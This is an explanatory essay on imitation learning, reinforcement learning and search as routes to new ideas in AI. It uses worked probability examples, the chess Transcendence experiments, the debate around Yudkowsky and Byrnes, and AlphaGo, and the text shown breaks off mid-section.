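# Imitation, reinforcement learning and search as sources of new ideas in AI

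## What imitation, reinforcement learning and search are, and what counts as a new idea

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train it on text that people wrote, and its output resembles that text. The question of whether a machine can produce ideas of its own is much older. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Franceschelli's thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (2025), opens with her words and argues that today's models have a related limit because they are trained only to imitate, and that reinforcement learning could loosen it. Judging that claim requires knowing what each kind of training rewards and what "new" means.

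### Two ways to train, and search

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one of the four at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next set. The program can draw an unlikely token at any step, though it rarely does.

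Researchers who study decision-making call such a rule a policy. A policy gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a chess program, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the tokens in its vocabulary.

Imitation learning trains a policy to give high probability to the actions found in recorded examples. Next-token training is imitation learning on a very large scale, with human text as the record. It adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

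$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a real text, $T$ is the number of predictions, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token was "all" and the model had given it a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is 0.82. If the model had given it 0.08, the loss would be 2.53. The loss depends only on how strongly the model expected what the writer wrote. It doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful, so a false sentence in the training text affects the network in the same way as a true one.

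As Franceschelli points out, the model learns to imitate the distribution behind the texts, meaning the regularities that make some texts more likely than others. A model that has learned those regularities can write sentences that nobody has written before, so learning to imitate does not necessarily mean learning to copy. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has a different objective:

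$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Now $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a complete answer that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $r$ is the reward, a number that measures how good the answer is. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the policy's answers. Training makes the answers that earned more reward more likely. The formula contains no human examples. The model learns from the consequences of its own output, which it can't do in next-token training because the real preceding text is supplied at every position. Next-token training also needs a loss that can be differentiated, whereas Franceschelli notes that a reward can be any function, such as the result of running a program or a set of rules that a poem must satisfy.

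Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the base model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write down the policy that does best under this combined objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The base model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Each answer's new probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

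Search, the third ingredient, means trying several continuations and comparing them before committing to one. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer, a proof or a piece of code is correct. (RL in which a verifier supplies the reward is called RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.) A process verifier also judges unfinished answers, so a search can abandon a bad beginning early and try others. Monte Carlo tree search does this systematically, growing a tree of continuations and visiting the promising branches more often.

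If a system searches only when answering a question, its network doesn't change, and it has to search again for the next question. A system can also search during training and use the results as examples for the policy to learn from, as DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero did. A later version of the policy then immediately proposes what an earlier version had to search for.

### New, and also good

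An idea is new in the weakest sense if it is absent from the training data, and in a stronger sense if no person knows it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden draws a similar distinction in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004) between psychological creativity, where an idea is new to whoever has it, and historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The comparison is psychologically creative because she came up with it herself, but not historically creative because Shakespeare had already made it.

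An idea is new to a language model if it was absent from the model's training data. This is hard to check. One training corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe holds 156 billion tokens, and even if a search finds no matching sentence, the same idea may be there in other words. An idea can also be new to the model but already known to someone, such as a theorem that a mathematician never published or one published after the developers collected their data. Rediscovering such a theorem is good evidence of what the model can do, but it adds nothing to mathematics.

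Boden also sorts new ideas into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas that the rules of a conceptual space already allow. A conceptual space is Boden's term for a structured style of thought, such as chess, the sonnet or an area of chemistry. Move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was exploratory. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, as free verse did in poetry, so that people can think what they could not have thought before.

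Researchers disagree about how many of Boden's three kinds of creativity a language model can achieve. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that a model relying on the distribution of its training data can manage combination and exploration at most, though this was a judgement on the training methods of its day. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) instead treats all three kinds as operations that a search can carry out, and defines transformation as changing the assumptions that determine which solutions are allowed. Some writers would drop the scheme. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden built it around a human creator, and that academics cling to it because it lets them classify AI as sophisticated search and therefore as "not really creative". This objection has some merit where intention or the creator's own surprise is at issue. It matters less for a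 proof or a molecule, which works or fails regardless of who found it. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) still uses the three kinds to classify what music systems produce.

Boden's scheme is also hard to apply to language models, because whether an idea explores a space or transforms it depends on how one defines the space. Any idea that people can write down is a string of tokens, so a model that founded a new branch of mathematics would be transforming mathematics while also exploring the space of strings. Boden's kinds describe how far an idea is from what people already think, but not how hard that idea is for a given system to reach.

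It is easy to produce something new. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{100}$ strings of twenty tokens, and one picked at random is almost certainly one that nobody has written, but it will also be gibberish. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) says that novelty without value gives arbitrary or incoherent ideas. Boden includes value in her definition of creativity and thinks that judging it is the hard part. She describes programs that evolved coloured images by making random changes to their own rules. A person had to pick the best images in each generation, because nobody could state the aesthetic criteria clearly enough for the program to apply them. A program for finding leaks in oil pipelines could do its own selecting, because the criteria were clear. To have good new ideas, a system therefore needs some way of judging them, such as a verifier, an experiment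 or somebody's opinion, and these differ enormously in cost and reliability.

### What it costs to find an idea

Suppose that a model has probability $p$ of producing a correct answer to a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, a formula used in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). This chance is about 63 per cent when $n$ equals $1/p$, about 95 per cent when $n$ is three times as large, and close to zero when $n$ is far below $1/p$. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem is therefore likely to solve it within a few thousand attempts, but a verifier is needed to pick out the correct answer.

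Suppose a proof has thirty steps, and at each step the model has a 0.1 probability of choosing the right one. The probability of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is $0.1^{30}$, or $10^{-30}$. A computer that wrote a billion complete attempts every second would need some thirty trillion years on average, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. In practice, the model will never produce this proof by writing it out whole.

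The probability is still not zero. Wu and colleagues observe that the last stage of a language model's computation gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text that the generation rules permit has one too. (Many systems cut off the least likely tokens before drawing, which makes some texts impossible.) The model could therefore produce the proof, but it could also produce every other proof of that length and all the nonsense of that length, so we learn very little about the model from this. Most of the interesting disagreements about new ideas concern whether a model can reach them in practice, not merely whether they are possible.

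Suppose next that a verifier can check each step as the model makes it. The model generates first steps until one passes, which takes ten tries on average, then keeps that one and goes on to the second. At ten tries per step, a thirty-step proof takes 300 tries on average. The proof and the model's probabilities haven't changed, but the average numbers of tries for each step now add instead of multiplying.

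The observation is much older than language models. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. Opening it by blind trial takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. Simon had theorem-proving in mind, and compared the clicks to the signs of progress that a problem-solver uses to choose which line to pursue. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, prove a version for language models. Their generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is acceptable. For thirty digits, generating whole strings until one is acceptable takes about a billion tries, while checking each digit as it is generated takes sixty calls to the generator.

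The process verifier in that theorem must determine whether a partial answer can still be completed acceptably, which takes more than checking that the latest step is valid. A proof can consist entirely of valid inferences and still make no progress toward its conclusion. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing exactly how promising a partial answer is will usually be intractable, so in practice developers train a network to estimate it. They add that small errors in the estimate can build up over a long answer.

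Suppose the check passes every right step in the thirty-step proof, but also passes one wrong step in twenty. Then about 69 per cent of the steps that pass are right, and all thirty steps are right in about one run in 70,000. At some 200 tries a run, finding a correct proof takes roughly 14 million tries. That is far fewer than $10^{30}$ but far more than 300, and the search still needs a reliable verifier at the end to recognise the one good proof.

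Imitation supplies the probabilities in this calculation. If training on human proofs raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.1 to 0.5, writing the whole 30-step proof takes about a billion attempts. At 0.9, it takes about 24. Coverage is how much probability a model gives to good answers before any further training. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that coverage determines whether best-of-N sampling succeeds, and that next-token training tends to improve it if good answers appear reasonably often in the training data. Average loss is an unreliable guide to coverage because it can hide what happens to rare answers. In one of their experiments, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving.

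RL changes the same probabilities, in the direction of reward. But it learns from the policy's own attempts, so if only a finished proof is rewarded, a policy with $p=10^{-30}$ will in practice never get a reward. RL has to start on problems where some attempts succeed, and it reaches harder ones only if what the policy learns there carries over. Search can leave the probabilities unchanged and change how they combine. If there is a usable check on partial work, search can get each step right before trying the next, so the total number of attempts needed is roughly the sum of the attempts for each step instead of their product.

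## What a model trained only to imitate people can produce

Training a model to predict the next token lowers its loss, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better output. Suppose players reached the same chess position a thousand times in a collection of games. They castled 600 times, pushed a pawn 300 times and left the queen to be captured 100 times, and castling is the best move. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90 on these moves. A model that castles 98 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly plays much better chess, but its loss is 1.85. Training therefore pushes the model toward losing its queen one time in ten, as the players did.

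The same holds for any text. Write $\bar f$ for the actual mix of what people did next, and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar f}\left[-\log q(y)\right]=H(\bar f)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how varied people's choices were and does not depend on the model. The second measures the mismatch between the model and people, and is zero only when $q$ equals $\bar f$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the model exactly copies the mixture of people in the data.

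Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a model trained to imitate people can do better than those people. They say that a model transcends its sources when its average reward is higher than that of the best person among them. In their setting, this can't happen if the program draws moves straight from the model's probabilities, because the model's average reward is then the average of the individual people's rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them.

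The proof assumes that everyone faces the same situations equally often. But in real text, the words so far usually hold clues about who is writing. After the opening of a physics paper, for example, the mixture of people the model imitates consists mostly of physicists. A well-chosen prompt can therefore get a model to imitate people who are more skilled at the task, though it is still imitating people.

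### Turning the mixture into a vote

A program that draws from a model can reshape the probabilities first. The usual way is to choose a number $\tau$, called the temperature, and replace each probability $p(y)$ with

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones rarer. In the chess position above, the probability of castling rises from 0.6 to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5, and to more than 0.999 at 0.1. Close to zero, the program always plays the most likely move, so it doesn't lose the queen.

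Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence depends on low temperature in their setting. The model's probability for each move is the share of people who would choose it, so picking the most likely move amounts to taking a vote among them.

Suppose 101 players have each faced a position with two plausible moves. Each finds the right one 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that has learned from their choices, sampled at a temperature of 1, is right about 60 per cent of the time, like any one of them. Near zero it plays the move that most of them chose, which is the right one whenever at least 51 players found it:

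$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

So the model is right about 98 per cent of the time, although nobody who taught it does better than 60.

A model can learn to pick the right move even when only a minority of players choose it, as long as the other players' mistakes are scattered. In another case that Zhang and colleagues analyse, each player is expert in one kind of position and moves at random in all the others. With ten such players and thirty legal moves, the one who understands the position always plays the right move and the other nine guess. Over many games, the right move gets about 13 per cent of the choices and every other move about 3 per cent, so a model trained on those games picks the right move when sampled at low temperature.

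Majority voting can also amplify errors. If each of the 101 players has only a 40 per cent chance of finding the right move, because the wrong one looks more natural, the vote is right about 2 per cent of the time, and adding more such players lowers that further. If all of them learned the same faulty opening from the same book, their errors aren't independent, and their combined vote carries no more information than a single player's.

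For new ideas, the important case is a good move that hardly anybody plays. Suppose one player in a hundred finds it and the rest play the standard reply. The model plays it once in a hundred games at a temperature of 1, about once in ten thousand at 0.5, and about once in $10^{20}$ at 0.1, which in practice is never. Temperature adjusts a move's probability only according to how common the move is, so lowering it also suppresses equally rare bad moves, and raising it makes them more likely again. Getting the good move without the bad ones takes some other way of telling them apart.

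### Chess players with a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of games, without showing them a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated below 1000, another from players below 1300 and a third from players below 1500. Each network played a hundred games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three strengths, and forfeited a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

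At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The first was therefore rated hundreds of points above every player it learned from. Most of the improvement came from relatively few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first network's average chance of winning only from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions the chance rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the theory, since a weak player often plays sensibly for most of a game and then makes one terrible move. If different players go wrong in different places, the vote removes many of the terrible moves and keeps the sensible ones.

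The network with the cap of 1500 didn't beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues think its data held too little variety. A player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000 who makes random slips, because stronger players tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In positions common enough to measure, the variety of moves did fall as the cap rose. But three datasets are little evidence, and the experiment doesn't rule out a limit in the network itself. The two successful networks both stopped near 1500, and a network of this size that isn't given the board position may not get much further whatever data it is trained on.

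The network plays the sensible move every time, while the players it imitated did so only most of the time, and that consistency is a great advantage in chess. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say that it gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised, so the result shouldn't be read as a machine discovering chess ideas.

### Pooling and joining what different people know

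In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways besides voting that a model can outperform its sources, and they study all three in an invented world. They took the structure of a real database of facts, gave every person, place and thing a made-up name, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about the invented world. Then they trained the small language model GPT-2 on the paragraphs. Because the names were fictional, the model could not have learned the facts elsewhere.

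Voting worked even better here than in chess. Each expert had a 20 per cent chance of being right about any given fact, and its errors differed from those of the others. A model trained on data from a hundred experts completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero, but did about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

Abreu and colleagues then look at what happens when people write mainly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own field and 20 per cent in the other's, so each scores 55 per cent on an even mix. Suppose also that the lawyer wrote 95 per cent of the text about law, and the cryptographer 95 per cent of the text about cryptography. A model that copies the text exactly, at a temperature of 1, scores about 87 per cent without needing a vote, because it answers most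 questions as the expert in that field would. The model does well because people write more on the subjects where they are more often right, which is presumably a large part of why a chatbot can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky. It does badly on subjects where most of the text comes from people who know little about them.

Unlike these two effects, the last one can produce an answer that was missing from the data. Suppose one expert knows who employs a certain woman, and another knows which city that employer has its offices in. Neither can say which city the woman's employer is in. But each expert answers some other two-step questions for which it knows both facts, so the training text shows how to combine such facts. If combining two facts is a simpler pattern for the network to learn than memorising every answer separately, the model can apply that pattern to facts that no single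 expert knew together, and give a correct answer that was absent from the training data and that none of the experts knew.

This is Boden's combinational creativity on a very small scale, and the first result in this section that deserves to be called a new idea. But the sources supplied the two facts and the way of joining them, and the experimenters supplied the question. A million facts form about half a trillion pairs, nearly all of them pointless to combine, and the model's training doesn't teach it which pairs are worth considering.

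### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, thinks that treating a copy of a crowd as the best conceivable model misleads people about how capable a model trained only to imitate people could become. His *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a list on the internet in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can easily write such a line by picking the primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting it has to work out the primes from the product. For large numbers, this is so hard that widely used encryption depends on the difficulty.

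If the first prime has 300 digits, a model that can't factor has to guess nearly all of them. By the loss formula, each guessed digit adds about 2.3 to the loss, for a total of about 690. A model that could factor would avoid almost all of that loss, so training would keep favouring the ability to factor, even though the writer didn't need it.

Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. People spend hours polishing a paragraph that the model must predict as it goes along. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Even human mistakes support his point, since predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes more understanding than making it. He compares the model to an actress who gets all your errors right when she plays you but is not as error-prone as you are.

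This argument against a ceiling works, because the objective still favours improvement after a model reaches the level of the people who wrote the text. The post also claims that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that being a human has no ceiling at human ability either, since a cleverer person would do it better. Another pointed out that a fact about the training task doesn't determine what sort of system the training produces. (*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* takes this further, arguing that people are also predictors of their next sensation at one level of description, and that this doesn't tell us much about how they think.) These objections don't refute the narrower claim that there is no ceiling, but that claim is only about incentives. Training finds the improvements that are easiest to find, and Yudkowsky himself says that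 GPT models obviously won't learn to factor large numbers this way.

By the loss formula, a perfect predictor would write what people write, in the same proportions. Given the first half of a mediocre essay, it would produce a mediocre second half, even if it used great intelligence to work out who the author was. Given the heading "Proof" after a conjecture that nobody in its training data had managed to prove, it would most likely write a wrong proof, because attempts of that kind in the data were wrong. Its ability might be far beyond ours, but its output would still look like ours. To get output that shows this ability, people would have to find some way of asking for it, or train the model further on something other than resemblance to people.

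An exception that matters for science is text whose content depends on facts outside the writer's control. In Yudkowsky's list of primes, arithmetic determines the factors, and in a results section, the experiment determines the results. Suppose the text describes how to make and test an alloy that nobody has made before. To predict the next paragraph well, a model would have to work out how strong the alloy is, which no metallurgist would yet know. A model that predicts such text well could therefore tell people something they don't know. We can't tell from this argument how far ordinary training gets in this direction, since copying the style of a results section also lowers the loss and is far easier.

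### Sutton on novelty without evaluation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, was much less impressed by what prediction can do in his May 2026 speech, *AI Creativity and Discovery*. According to The Decoder's report, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he built the speech on an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that its good parts aren't novel and its novel parts aren't good. He thinks this describes much of generative AI. Good output usually owes its quality to the material the model learned from, and when the output departs from that material, the system has no way to check whether the change is an improvement. If the question was factual, people call the departure a hallucination.

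According to Sutton, discovery requires a system to try many possibilities (variation), find out how well each one does (evaluation), and keep the successful ones (selective retention). He finds the same pattern in evolution, the scientific method, planning, search and reinforcement learning. Generative models are good at variation, but they mainly lack evaluation, and without it they have no basis for selecting which ideas to keep. Sutton says that when such a model produces a new idea, "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

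In the speech, Sutton criticizes what he calls ordinary generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their own output as they run, rather than AI in general. He calls several existing systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", among them AlphaGo, with its move 37, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. Each of these systems has a way to check its work, such as the result of a game, the verification of a proof or an attempt to run a program. A person can also do the evaluation, for example by looking through twenty generated images and keeping one. So a model that fails Sutton's test alone may pass it as part of a larger system, and most of the AI systems that people now use for research are larger systems of this kind.

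Taken literally, the joke is false even of purely imitative models. The model that joins two experts' facts gives a new and correct answer without evaluating anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more serious example, and an awkward one for Sutton because he lists it as an exception. DeepMind trained it mainly on shapes that laboratories had already determined, with no reward for exploring, yet it predicts shapes that nobody had determined, often accurately. As with the alloy, this works because nature supplied the examples, and the patterns in them hold for proteins outside the data.

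A language model may also learn some ability to evaluate ideas, because human text includes many book reviews, referee reports, corrections and refutations. A model that has learned to predict these can be asked what a critic would say about its own idea. However, this criticism comes from the same mixture of human writing as the idea. It will be good at catching mistakes that people often catch, but much less dependable on ideas that critics would misjudge, which sometimes include important new ones.

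Sutton's position is easier to defend as a claim about selecting ideas than as a claim about what models can produce. He grants that good new ideas turn up. Read this way, his position is consistent with the effect of sampling at a higher temperature, which makes both rare good moves and rare blunders more likely, so that only a test can tell them apart.

Sutton also complains that standard networks can lose some of their capacity to learn as training goes on. The random weights they start with give training plenty to select from early on, but he wants systems that keep trying out new structure for as long as they run. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had earlier argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

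### Small errors over a long task

A model trained only to imitate people may not match them at developing ideas, let alone go beyond them. Developing an idea takes many steps, and robotics researchers have long known that a model that imitates single steps well can still imitate long tasks badly. Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The recordings show the car in the middle of the road and almost never with two wheels on the grass. When the network makes a small error, the car drifts into a situation the driver never demonstrated, where another error is more likely.

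Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if an imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, rather than $T\epsilon$. The bound grows with the square of $T$ because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and, in the worst case, the imitator gets everything wrong after its first mistake, it makes about 5 mistakes on average over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. Over 200 steps it makes about 19, nearly four times as many as over 100.

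*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) presents one remedy, a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert says what it should have done in the situations that result. The learner then sees how to recover from its mistakes, and the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Language models don't get this help from next-token training, because nobody corrects the partial text they write themselves.

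For years the square looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of it comes from how earlier researchers measured error. Earlier analyses counted the steps at which imitator and expert disagreed. The logarithmic loss, which language models use, adds up over a sequence to the log-probability of the whole sequence. Making it small therefore makes whole sequences resemble the expert's, and not just single steps. Write $n$ for the number of recorded sequences, $H$ for their length, $R$ for the largest total reward a sequence can earn and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies the learner chooses among. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the guaranteed shortfall in reward changes, up to constants, as follows:

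$$\frac{R\,H\log|\Pi|}{n}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

When the total reward is fixed, the new guarantee does not depend on the task's length, so for tasks of a thousand steps it requires about a thousandth as many recordings as the old one. If reward arrives at every step, the total grows with the length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

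The theorem requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If it learns a separate policy for each step, error again grows with the square of the task's length when rewards arrive at every step. Error can also grow this way when the expert acts partly at random, as people writing text surely do, unless a wrong step does little harm because one can recover from it. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, an imitator of a simulated walking robot did no worse on long tasks than on short ones, and the same was true for an Atari game. Length also mattered little for generated text, though they call those results more nuanced.

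This makes compounding error a weaker objection to language models than people often suppose. A model can write a long text without drifting into nonsense, and human text contains many examples of writers noticing a mistake and recovering. But the theorem is less useful for new ideas than it seems. It bounds how far the imitator falls short of the expert, and with unlimited data that gap shrinks to zero, which makes the imitator a perfect copy. The bound doesn't cover situations that the expert never enters, and a writer with a really new idea is in such a situation as soon as they have it.

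### Imitating people who learn

People can make progress in unfamiliar situations. A mathematician with a strange new idea is confused for weeks, but gradually comes to understand it, and after a year thinks with it as easily as with arithmetic. This suggests that a model that imitates people well enough might learn too.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a network cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. In his example, one network learns to play the video game *Breakout* by reinforcement learning, starting from random play and improving over a million rounds. A second network is trained to imitate the first through that whole history, and then its weights are fixed. Byrnes says the second network will not keep improving over the next ten million moves and come to play far better than anything it saw its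 teacher do. The teacher improved because a program kept changing its weights. The imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its temporary activations, the numbers it computes while reading its input.

Byrnes proposes a different thought experiment for language models, in which a model is trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can read while answering. He predicts that the model won't be able to build on the subject. Someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors, or the sentences that explain it. A student overcomes this because her brain changes as she reads, so by the second month the first chapter has become easy. The model's weights stay the same for every token it writes.

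Other contributors replied that the model can write notes. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits the number of sequential reasoning steps. But each token the last layer produces goes back in at the first layer, so a long chain of notes can hold many more steps than one pass. Byrnes answers that notes are just more text to learn from, like a textbook. If this model can't learn eigenvectors from any textbook within a single pass, it can't learn them from its own notes either. Similarly, a student who sent her notes back in time to herself would still have to spend weeks learning the material.

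This answer seems too quick. A good explanation puts a new concept into terms the reader already has, and a model's notes could do this step by step, defining each concept through the previous one. As one of Byrnes's critics points out, later passes can also reuse the activations that the model computed while reading earlier text, so they don't start from nothing. The limited capacity of the notes does look like a real obstacle. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a hundred thousand tokens of notes carry at most about 200 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes. An experiment would have to settle whether 200 kilobytes can hold an understanding of linear algebra, and Byrnes says nobody has run one. He also cites the way language models fall back on familiar concepts when people use them for very unusual work. This is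 weak support, because it depends on which models people have tried, and those models were trained with more than imitation.

The closest thing to a direct test predates the debate. For *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues recorded the entire learning histories of reinforcement learning programs, from their first attempts to expert play, on many versions of a task. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action in these histories. Then they froze its weights and gave it new versions of the task.

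In one task, Dark Room, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid looking for a goal it can't see, and receives a reward when it gets there. It has twenty steps per attempt, and the goal stays in the same place from one attempt to the next. The frozen transformer started badly and improved with each attempt until its play was close to the best possible, and it needed fewer attempts than the program whose history it had imitated. In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which can be placed in 6,561 combinations. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training and still did nearly as well as possible on mostly new ones. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to improve in most of the tasks because its examples contained no searching to imitate. The context also had to be long enough to hold several attempts, and the learning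 disappeared when it held only a fraction of one.

So imitation can produce a model that improves through trial and error without any change to its weights, provided that the records it imitates show improvement. This important result counts against any blanket claim that imitators can't learn. But it falls short of what Byrnes is asking about, because a very simple rule would produce the same improvement in Dark Room: wander until a reward arrives, then keep going straight back to that spot. A program following this rule learns where the goal is without inventing a better way to search. The histories also ran until the original program had mastered its task, so the transformer was trained on excellent play, and it ended up slightly worse than the original program.

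The strongest evidence in the study comes from a game with ten levers. During training, the odd-numbered levers gave rewards more often in 95 per cent of cases, but in the test the even-numbered ones did. A model that had only learned to prefer odd levers would have done badly. The transformer tried the levers, found the good ones and did almost as well as the standard algorithm it had imitated, so it had learned a procedure for finding good levers that still worked when the good levers changed. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post reported a similar small result with a different kind of network, which had imitated this algorithm over 50 steps and went on learning correctly up to the hundredth. However, trying every option and then keeping to the most rewarding ones is about as simple as a learning procedure can be, and inventing linear algebra requires much more.

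Some of Byrnes's critics attribute the difficulty to the transformer, not to imitation. Since a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can carry out only a limited number of learning steps in one pass, whatever method trained it. A network with a very large internal memory, updated at every step, could in principle imitate a learning algorithm indefinitely. Byrnes agrees, but doubts that training would ever find such a network or that anyone could afford to run it. He expects lasting learning to come from a program that changes the model's weights, and he wouldn't count that as imitation even if the model had started by copying people.

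He also describes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Researchers would record a reinforcement learning program while it is still mediocre, stop well before it becomes good, and train a transformer on the recording. A transformer that has learned how to learn should keep improving from where the recording stopped and find strategies that its teacher had not yet found, while one that has only learned what the teacher did should level off at about the teacher's last recorded performance. Byrnes has looked through several papers on in-context reinforcement learning for a performance curve that keeps rising past that level, and has not found one.

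## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero went beyond human play

Between 2015 and 2017, DeepMind built programs for the board game Go that learned from human games and then surpassed human players, followed by one that learned without any human games. These programs show what was needed, beyond imitation, to play good moves that people wouldn't have played. They can't be used to answer Byrnes's question about frozen imitators, because their weights kept changing during training.

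In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible games. No computer can search them all, so a program has to pick out the moves worth considering and judge positions long before the game ends. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to do both.

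### From human games to AlphaGo

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players. Silver and colleagues trained a policy network on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played online. Training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen, just as next-token training raises the probability of the word that comes next in a text. On new positions, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program. The team also trained a much simpler policy that matched the human's move only 24 per cent of the time but chose a move in two microseconds, while the network took three milliseconds.

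A copy of the policy network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward $z$ was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training changed the network's weights $\rho$ after each game according to

$$\Delta\rho\;\propto\;z\,\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a\mid s)}{\partial\rho}$$

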